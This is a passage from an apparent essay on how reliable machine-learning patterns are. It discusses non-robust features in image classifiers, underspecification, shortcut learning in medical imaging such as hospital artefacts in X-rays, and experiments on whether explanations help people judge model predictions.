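2. For each training picture they chose a new class. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog became a cat and every cat became a ship.
3. They altered the picture very slightly, until the network put it in the new class. To a person the picture looked the same as before.
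4. They gave the altered picture the label of its new class. A person looking through the collection would think that the labels were wrong.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a normally trained network gets 95.3 per cent of the test pictures right, and guessing would get 10 per cent. The network trained on randomly relabelled pictures got 63.3 per cent right, and the one trained on pictures relabelled by the fixed rule got 43.7 per cent. On a selection from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, random relabelling gave 87.9 per cent and the fixed rule gave 64.4 per cent.

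The result for the fixed rule is lower but more surprising. What a person could see in those pictures always went with the wrong label, so every picture that looked like a dog had the label "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would have called ordinary dogs cats and scored close to zero. The network scored 43.7 per cent, so it must often have relied on the tiny alterations instead. Those alterations can only have helped if ordinary pictures of cats contain something similar.

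Ilyas and colleagues concluded that image models pick up real regularities in the data, which look like errors to people only because people can't see them. When the team built a training set that left out most of these regularities, the networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on normal pictures. The team also concluded that as long as a model relies on such regularities, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and true to the model.

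### Replies and later findings

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of features that people can see, and calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one experiment with random labels. Eric Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the second network was in effect copying the first. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description, but replied that the second network could have copied only the features that people cannot see, because such pictures offered nothing else to copy.

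In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He trained ten extra networks and searched for alterations that fooled his target network but not the others. These alterations fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, while alterations made in the usual way fooled the new network 52.1 per cent of the time. When he repeated the experiment with the fixed rule, the network trained on pictures with his alterations got only 2.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right, compared with 23.7 per cent for the network trained on pictures with the usual alterations.

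He also built a case in which the data contained no fragile features. A network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. Trying to fit the wrong labels made the network so sensitive that a tiny change to a picture could reverse almost any answer. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to explain every adversarial example, and that their argument required only that some of them depend on useful features. That seems fair, but it also means that someone who finds a model relying on an invisible pattern can't yet tell whether the pattern exists in the world or only in the model.

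Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the invisible features are useful under more than one way of learning. They trained networks on pictures that contained only non-robust features, using four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches, and a simple classifier then uses what they have learned. They compared each result with the same method's accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 per cent of that accuracy under every method, whereas non-robust features kept only 31 per cent under the worst. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for a particular way of learning.

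This standard is demanding because a feature has to pass under the least favourable of the four methods. A detail that distinguishes cats from dogs may not help much with filling in missing patches. The result is evidence against the invisible features being as real as ears and tails, but it does not show that they are absent from ordinary pictures.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a more recent explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has internal units by letting them overlap. The overlap usually does little harm, because few of the properties are present in any one picture. But an attacker can add a trace of many properties that overlap with a single target, and the traces add up, as in the lender's sum. In small artificial networks that squeezed 100 properties into 20 units,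 more overlap made the networks easier to fool, and training them against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. They say researchers still do not agree on what causes adversarial examples.

Models and people may also differ less in what they detect than the 2019 experiment suggests. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained image models to resist small alterations and then searched for slightly larger ones that would still fool them. These alterations also changed the judgements of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random alterations of the same size did not.

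### Useful side effects of the instrument

Buckner suggests that some of the patterns people cannot see in images are artefacts, which are regular effects of the instrument or the method of processing. Much of this debate leaves out that possibility and assumes that such a pattern must be either a real property of the things in the picture or random noise. His simplest example is lens flare, the streaks and discs that a bright light leaves on a photograph. A flare shows where the light was and how strong, but nothing at the scene looked like the flare, and a different lens would have produced a different one. We can use flares as evidence because we know what causes them. Someone who did not know might mistake the discs for real objects in the sky.

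The blurred knots in the lender's pictures are artefacts in this sense, since they predict default only because of where the camera stands. A lender who understood this could keep the camera, fix it, or stop treating the pattern as a fact about shoes. Without that understanding, the lender would have the same held-out score but would not know what to watch for.

Buckner accepts that some features people can't see are real. Some birds, for example, have a fourth kind of colour receptor and see strong, real contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. He speculates that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, may succeed by using complicated patterns that are spread along the whole protein and that biologists cannot take in. Rejecting all such patterns would mean losing useful predictions, but anyone who accepted them all would risk mistaking artefacts, such as lens flare in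 a photograph, for real features.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell reliable features from those that are only accurate. Researchers could classify the strange features and find out which design choices produce each kind. They could check whether a feature also appears when they use quite different methods on the same data, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any single survey. Or they could intervene on a feature and see whether what it predicts changes too. Buckner once had visual migraines whenever he cycled through a certain German forest on a sunny day. The migraines were a perfect sign of where he was, but treating them would not have changed the forest.

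Li and colleagues in effect ran the second check, and the non-robust features did badly. The intervention test is too strict if the goal is only prediction. Brightness at night, for example, would fail it even though it helps predict the tides. Buckner himself allows that some sciences may have to make do with less.

### Fifty networks with the same score

Even a lender who knew exactly why knots, commas and pen pressure correlate with default might not know which of these patterns its model uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out cases. The procedure then returns one of them more or less by accident.

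In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the arbitrary choices made during training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary held-out pictures, the networks were right 75.9 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one network in six scores below 17.3 per cent and another one in six scores above 22.1. The scores on ordinary pictures gave no useful indication of which networks would do better or worse on the pixelated ones.

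More data did not solve the problem. A larger network, first trained on another huge collection of pictures, reached 86.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On very low-contrast versions, it averaged 46.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Something similar happens with polygenic scores. Neighbouring variants are so strongly correlated that researchers usually keep only one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants. All predicted about equally well in British people. Their accuracy varied much more in people of other backgrounds, and scores that did better in British people were only slightly more likely to do better in the others (rank correlation 0.135).

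The clearest illustration in the paper is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at the rate

β − 1/D

and early case counts reveal nothing except this one number. Take a growth rate of 0.3 a day. It fits a disease with β = 1.3 that lasts one day, and equally a disease with β = 0.4 that lasts ten. The early curves are identical. But in the first epidemic about 3 per cent of the population are infected at the peak, and in the second about 40 per cent. No held-out test on early cases could separate the two. Epidemiologists get round the problem with knowledge from elsewhere, by studying how long patients stay infectious and how often people meet.

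Even a perfect test score does not show that a pattern is reliable. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, in which a network learned to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres shared a centre in a high-dimensional space and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million examples, the network made no mistakes on ten million new points. Yet the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions, so it would have assigned some points on each sphere to the other. A person who measured a few points' distances from the centre would have found the right rule almost at once.

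### Does anyone need to know the reason?

Premise 2 seems right with a small correction. How long a pattern lasts depends partly on what links the features to the outcome, and that link need not be causal. It also depends on which of many equally accurate patterns training happened to produce, which has more to do with the model than the world. The two epidemics, the 50 networks and the three stories about the knot all show that cases that agree on every available test can differ once conditions change.

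People can sometimes rely on a pattern without knowing the reason for it. Suppose an archive wants to use a model to sort a million old loan files by whether the borrower defaulted, based on details in the application forms. It picks 20,000 files at random, looks up the outcomes, and finds that the model sorts 95 per cent of them correctly. The archive can then be confident that the model will sort close to 95 per cent of the rest correctly, even if the model relies on commas and nobody ever finds out why they predict default. This is because the sample was random and no new files will be added, and it would be just as true of a grue-like rule.

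Some conditions always change, so a lender that wants to use the same argument for next year's applicants has to claim that none of the relevant ones will. If it knew that the pattern depended on the camera, it could keep the camera and ignore the fashion for slip-on shoes. If it does not know what the pattern depends on, then the camera, the shoes, the local employer and the time of year could each matter, and it has no way to decide which to hold fixed. It could test the model under many different conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend, and this can reveal a weakness even if nobody understands the cause. But choosing those conditions requires at least a rough idea of what the pattern might depend on.

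## Medical images: real signals and shortcuts that look alike

Neural networks can detect things in medical images that no doctor can see. When doctors and computer scientists looked into what several of these patterns depend on, some turned out to come from patients' bodies and others from the way hospitals take and store images. In at least one case, researchers still disagree about how much comes from each.

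Medical studies usually report a model's accuracy as an AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in patients whose photographs were not used in training. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors do no better than chance at this task.

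The photographs came from UK Biobank and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. UK Biobank used one model of camera, and about 90 per cent of its participants were White. EyePACS used several kinds of camera in more than 300 clinics, and most of its patients were Hispanic. The AUC was 0.97 in both groups. A shortcut could explain this only if photographers treated men differently from women, and in the same way everywhere, which seems unlikely. But the networks had trained on pictures from both sources, so this did not test them on a new source.

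Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that count most towards a network's prediction. Ophthalmologists examined the maps for 100 pictures without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mostly marked the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, the team made the maps with smaller, less accurate networks, so the main networks may have worked differently. Heat maps also show only which parts of a picture matter, so the ophthalmologists still did not know what about the disc differs between men and women.

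In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), researchers trained a network on 4,746 retinal photographs and used heat maps and similar tools to guess which measurable details might differ between the sexes. They drew up a shortlist of guesses using 100 new photographs, then tested it on another 400 to weed out any that had passed only by luck. They found significant differences in this second set.

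Larger studies have also found small differences. In about 28,000 photographs from *The German National Cohort*, women had slightly denser blood vessels than men and a slightly higher ratio of artery width to vein width. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found that women's retinas are thinner around the point of sharpest vision, after allowing for the length of the eye.

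The signal therefore seems to be real anatomy, and a network could plausibly reach 0.97 by adding up many small differences. But nobody has fully explained which features the networks use. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described them as elusive, and compared the networks to chess programs that find the best move without anyone knowing why it is best.

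### Race from X-rays

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. The study used self-reported race and treated it as a social category rather than a biological one. Networks trained on chest X-rays from one of three American collections identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on that collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two.

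The team then tested whether the networks were relying on body weight, diagnoses or bone density. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a list of each patient's diagnoses did no better than 0.61. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team dimmed the brightest parts of the images to hide bone density. Networks trained on the dimmed images still scored 0.94 to 0.96.

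Damaging the pictures did not remove the signal either:

- **Filtering.** The team trained some networks on pictures that contained only broad shapes and others on pictures that contained only fine texture. Networks of the first kind did well until the pictures became obviously blurred. Networks of the second kind did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.
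- **Noise and blur.** Adding noise to the test pictures reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- **Shrinking.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 for pictures of 160 by 160 pixels. Even pictures of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance.
- **Cropping.** The team cut each picture into nine squares. Networks trained without any one of the squares could still tell White patients from others with an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single square scored 0.87 or 0.88 if it came from the top row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 if it came from the bottom.

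Banerjee and colleagues could not say what the networks were using. They doubted that differences in scanners and hospital routines were enough to explain the networks' results, because the networks also worked at other hospitals and because, in two of the collections, all patients had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same procedures.

Later work gives a larger role to how staff take the X-rays. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam passes from front to back. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that this choice of view contributes a good deal to the detection of race, and that a network can identify race from the number of pixels of each shade of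 grey, without their positions.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) produced altered X-rays to see which changes made a model more likely to classify a patient as Black. Lower collarbones were one such change, and a panel of experts suspected that they reflected the view from which the X-ray was taken. The panel also considered bone loss, which can bend the upper spine and lower the collarbones. But bone loss is less common among Black patients, so it would have led the model to associate them with higher collarbones, not lower ones. The panel could rule out bone loss only because someone had first translated the pattern into a feature that doctors have a name for.

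In heart scans the signal seems to be a mixture of real features of the patient and image artefacts. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (2024) found that networks recognised race mainly from areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and artefacts. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a tool that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, goes further and concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race. That may be right, but a list of differences does not by itself show how much of the accuracy each one explains.

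The networks' success at other hospitals is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021. If Black patients get bedside X-rays more often than White patients at most American hospitals, a network that relied on the X-ray view would identify race well at most of them. The pattern would then be reliable but have little to do with anatomy. On present evidence, the networks detect race accurately in many places, probably through a combination of anatomy and hospital practice in unknown proportions.

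Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced only its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the network contained information about race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* points out that a model that can learn race does not necessarily use it. If using race led a disease-detection model to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the X-rays.

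### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) set out to predict things an X-ray could not possibly show. Using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease, they trained simple networks to predict which patients drank beer and which ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The researchers said there was no "hidden truth about beans or beer" in people's knees, as Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports, but also that the predictions were not due to chance.

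The study collected its X-rays at several clinical centres. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a network could identify which centre a knee X-ray came from with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The centres' patients also differed. If people near one centre drink more beer than people near another, a network that recognises the centre can predict beer drinking more accurately without detecting anything in the knee.

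Removing the clue hardly helped. Dartmouth Health, where the team is based, says the networks learned other patterns instead, and could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Some arithmetic shows why removing one confounder may achieve so little. Suppose that ten independent clues contribute equally to the beer model, and that its scores follow a bell curve among drinkers and another among non-drinkers. Let s be the distance between the middles of the two curves, in standard deviations. Then

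AUC = Φ(s/√2)

and each clue adds the same amount to s². With all ten clues the AUC is 0.73. If the researchers removed one of them completely, it would fall only to 0.72, and after they had removed five it would still be 0.67. Real clues also overlap. If each centre has its own make of scanner, then hiding the centre's label from the network makes no difference as long as it can still recognise the scanner.

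### Pneumonia, Covid-19 and the mark of the hospital

Radiologists can see pneumonia on chest X-rays, so it was unsurprising that networks seemed to detect it too. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

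Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 per cent of the pictures from Mount Sinai but only 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH. About 91 per cent of all the positive pictures therefore came from Mount Sinai, while 80 per cent of the negative ones came from the NIH. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the pictures from these two, so a pneumonia network could easily have learned such a rule. Within a single hospital, where the rule can't help to rank patients, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

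The team confirmed this by assembling several groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out pictures | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the difference between the hospitals grew, the held-out score went up and the score in Indiana went down. Someone who chose a model by its held-out score would have picked the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. A model that uses a shortcut may also have learned something real. The original network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained at a single hospital, though the margins of error overlap.

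Some of the hospital's marks were easy to see once people looked for them, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But the network could identify the hospital without the tokens. When the team divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 were each enough to do so with at least 95 per cent certainty.

Training and using a model at one hospital would not avoid the problem. A network could perfectly distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards, and the two had different rates of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues discovered how the network did this only later, when they looked through the images by hand. The emergency department used a different make of scanner, and the hospital stored that department's images with black and white reversed.

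Covid-19 produced an extreme case in 2020, when several teams announced networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. All the X-rays without Covid came from the NIH, while the 408 with it came from websites and figures in scientific papers. Even a trivial difference between the two sources was therefore a perfect clue to the disease.

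The network did well on held-out pictures but lost half its performance on pictures from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish pictures. They expected it to learn fewer shortcuts because both groups of patients came from the same region, but it also did much worse on pictures from elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem.

The researchers changed the pictures to find out what the network used. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a patient with Covid and a patient without it. This multiplied the odds of Covid that the network gave the second patient by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where shoulders tended to be in the Covid pictures, multiplied the odds by about 700.

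The network had probably learned some real signs of disease too. When DeGrave and colleagues used a second kind of network to make healthy X-rays look like Covid X-rays, it made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but it also changed the markers and the borders. They concluded that genuine signs of Covid accounted for only a minority of the first network's performance. They also warned that testing at a new hospital would not expose some shortcuts. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the view of the X-ray at hospitals they had never trained on, and either could be correlated with Covid at both the training hospitals and the new one.

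### A true pattern that could have killed patients

The best-known medical example, which does not involve images, comes from an American project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

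The rule was correct about the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

A held-out test would have confirmed the rule, and so would data from other hospitals that treated asthma patients in the same way. An experiment could have exposed the error, but only by withholding intensive care from people who needed it. Doctors caught it because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and could think of a reason the records suggested otherwise.

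The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the lender's. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They knew how to correct that rule, but they couldn't tell what other similar rules the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women also received especially quick treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project therefore used logistic regression. It had learned the same mistaken rule about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

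Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients. They trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the rest. It had an AUC of 0.857 and graphed the effect of each of the 46 features and of a few pairs of them. Asthma again appeared to protect patients, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspected that these last two effects had the same cause as the asthma effect, but wanted further investigation before removing either.

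Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under current care. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatments.

### Could anyone have told them apart beforehand?

| What the model predicts | AUC on held-out cases | Result on cases from elsewhere | What the pattern seems to be |
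|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from the retina | 0.97 | 0.97 in two very different groups, both used in training | Many small differences in anatomy |
| Race, from chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 for Black patients | 0.96–0.98 | Anatomy and hospital practice, in unknown proportions |
| Beer drinking, from the knee | 0.73 | No figure | Traces of the clinic, equipment and kind of patient |
| Pneumonia, from chest X-rays | 0.931 | 0.815 | Partly disease, partly the hospital |
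| Covid-19, from chest X-rays | High | About half the performance lost | Mostly the source of the picture |
| Death from pneumonia, from records | 0.857 | No figure | Partly the effect of treatment |

Held-out scores don't separate real signals from shortcuts. The pneumonia network scored almost as well as the retinal one. Among the lower scores, Poplin and colleagues' networks predicted whether someone smoked with an AUC of 0.71, slightly below the figure for beer. Their heat maps for smoking highlighted the blood vessels, where a doctor might expect damage, so smoking is probably the real signal of the two.

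How widely a pattern is spread over an image is also a poor guide to whether it is a real signal or a shortcut. Both race and the identity of the hospital showed up almost everywhere in an X-ray. A heat map that marks a sensible region is not enough either. *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images to see what networks relied on, warns that a model can use the correct region but the wrong feature within it.

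Common sense did somewhat better. Everyone knew in advance that knees do not show what people eat, which is why Hill and colleagues chose beans. But anyone relying on common sense would have wrongly rejected the retinal result, since nobody had thought that sex was visible in the retina, and wrongly accepted the pneumonia network, since pneumonia does appear on X-rays.

The warning signs for the pneumonia and Covid-19 networks were in the descriptions of the data, not in the models. Anyone could have read that one hospital had nearly thirty times the pneumonia rate of another, or that all the images with Covid-19 came from different sources than the images without it. No comparable sign showed that networks predicting sex from images of the retina used a real signal, while those predicting beer drinking from images of the knee used a shortcut.

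### What it took to find out

Data from other sites revealed much of the problem with pneumonia and Covid-19, but it cannot reveal a shortcut that exists at every site, such as the view of an X-ray or the habit of sending asthma patients to intensive care. Zech and colleagues also mention that chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, are common in images labelled as showing one. A model that relied on the drain could do well at any hospital but miss patients who had not yet been treated.

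Changing the picture gives more direct evidence, because it shows what the model uses and not just what it could use. One tool for this, RoentMod, makes realistic synthetic changes to chest X-rays to find shortcuts and correct them. Once someone has identified a confounder, they can sometimes train a model to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the view of the X-ray, and its model did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one. But DeGrave and colleagues could swap the markers only because they had noticed them, and an experimenter who had not thought of the view would not have trained a model to ignore it.

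In most of these cases, the decisive step depended on what people knew about medicine, and often on what they knew about how the data had been produced rather than about the pattern itself. Nobody could tell by looking at 36 regions of an X-ray that it came from the NIH, but people could find out who gets a bedside X-ray, which department bought which scanner, and where the Covid pictures came from. Similarly, the lender may never understand why commas go with default, but it can ask who installed the cameras, which branches lent to whom, and what happened to those borrowers afterwards. This weakens premise 3 of the argument, that people without an intuitive grasp of the data cannot tell why a pattern holds. They sometimes can if they know enough about where the data came from, though at Mount Sinai even the researchers who had assembled the pictures did not notice the reversed colours until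 a network had used them.

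## Whether people can tell good patterns from bad ones

The specialists who traced the shortcuts in X-rays could alter the images and find out where the images came from. A loan officer or a doctor on a ward usually sees only a prediction, perhaps with a short explanation. Premise 3 is mainly about people in that position, and researchers have run experiments on how well they judge models.

A person judging a pattern can mistakenly reject a sound one because it seems odd, or accept an unsound one because a plausible story comes to mind. A loan officer who dismisses the knot may be ignoring a good sign of carelessness. Another might reason that people who tie sloppy knots are sloppy with money, and never ask about the camera. Accepting every pattern would avoid the first mistake and rejecting every pattern would avoid the second, so a good judge has to accept sound patterns more often than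 unsound ones.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task for which people have almost no useful intuition. The reviews were of 20 hotels in Chicago. The 800 genuine ones came from TripAdvisor, and the 800 fake ones came from paid online workers who had only imagined a stay. The model was a weighted sum like the lender's, with a weight for each word, and it correctly classified 87 per cent of the reviews it had not been trained on.

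Each condition had 80 participants, recruited online. Each participant saw three practice examples and then judged 20 held-out reviews. Some also saw the model's verdict, and some saw a feature-level explanation, which shows the features that counted most towards one prediction. Here, the explanation shaded the ten most important words in the review, with darker shading for words that counted more.

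| What participants saw besides the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Shading words without showing the model's verdict raised people's accuracy only slightly above chance. The shading did not show whether a word suggested that the review was real or fake, and Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain came from the practice examples. One participant had noticed that the fake example was full of "my" and "I", and looked for those words in other reviews.

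Shaded words seem much more useful when shown with the verdict, where they raised accuracy by more than ten points, but participants could gain simply by agreeing more often with the model, which was usually right. They agreed with it on 78.7 per cent of the reviews when the shading marked the important words, on 73.4 per cent when the shading was random, and less often still when they saw the verdict alone.

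We can work out from these figures how well participants chose when to agree. Let a be the share of the model's correct verdicts that they accepted, and b the share of its wrong verdicts that they accepted. With shaded words, the rate of agreement and the accuracy give two equations:

0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787

0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725

Participants accepted an estimated 79 per cent of the model's correct verdicts and 74 per cent of its wrong ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The explanation made them more likely to accept the model's verdicts, but hardly any better at noticing when one was wrong. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 87 per cent of the time.

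Participants also paid little attention to the model's stated accuracy. Those told that it was about 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than tossing a coin, still followed it more often than those told nothing about its accuracy. This effect nearly disappeared when the message added that 50 per cent meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

### Teaching people the pattern

People might judge the model better if someone taught them what it had learned. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this with the same reviews in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*. The word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, whereas real guests mention particular places. Fake reviews also tend to use more emotional language and give fewer details about space and location.

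In the first experiment, 480 people took one of five short tutorials or none, then judged 20 reviews without help. One tutorial was a list of written guidelines, three were sets of ten worked examples, each chosen in a different way, and the last combined guidelines with examples. Participants who had taken a tutorial were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the model. Only two of the tutorials, the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples, were significantly better than no tutorial. Nearly three quarters of the people who took a tutorial said it was useful.

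In the second experiment, every participant took the combined tutorial, and most also got help with each review. Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent when the important words were shown in red if they suggested a fake review and in green if they suggested a genuine one. Also showing participants the guidelines and the model's verdict and accuracy did not improve their results significantly further.

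Of the 320 people who saw coloured words, 26 (about 8 per cent) did better than the model on the 20 reviews they were given. Lai and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that people and models together could outperform models alone. Luck may explain most of these cases. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time, a model is right 86 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the person will beat the model on about 7 per cent of sets of 20 reviews.

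A third experiment compared explanations from the weighted sum with explanations from BERT, a neural network for language. BERT was more accurate, getting 90.9 per cent of the test reviews right, but people did better with the words the weighted sum had picked out.

In interviews, 16 engineering students thought aloud as they worked. Of the 12 who saw worked examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why particular words counted, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Another student decided that long reviews must be fake because nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. But some came up with sensible ideas on their own, such as that a fake review had nothing specific to offer.

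Most of these students had learned to follow the pattern but not to judge it. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific point of comparison, and so no longer a sign of a fake. To foresee this, a student would need to know why the word counted, rather than just having memorised it. The pattern might also fail for fake reviews written by hotel managers, since they know details such as where the lifts are. All the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiments did not measure how well anyone could foresee such failures.

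### Looking for a fault nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing whether people can recognise an unsound pattern. They built models with known shortcuts, then checked whether explanations would reveal those shortcuts to someone who did not know what to look for.

To build a faulty model, the team added a mark to all the training pictures of one class. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as marks. They counted a model as faulty if adding the mark to other pictures made it choose the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time. A sound model did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

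Researchers tested three kinds of explanation, including heat maps, concept methods and training-point rankings. Concept methods measure how much a prediction depends on something a person has named in advance, such as "stripes". Training-point rankings list the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and examined pictures that contained it, most heat maps marked it. But a heat map can only mark a tag that is in the picture, and someone who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to choose pictures that have one. Heat maps also tended to mark the tag when the model didn't use it, so they could make a sound model look unreliable. The researchers had trouble detecting the blurred background with heat maps or concepts, even when they knew about it.

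The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to assess models that recognise dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, with warning | Faulty model, with warning |
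|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

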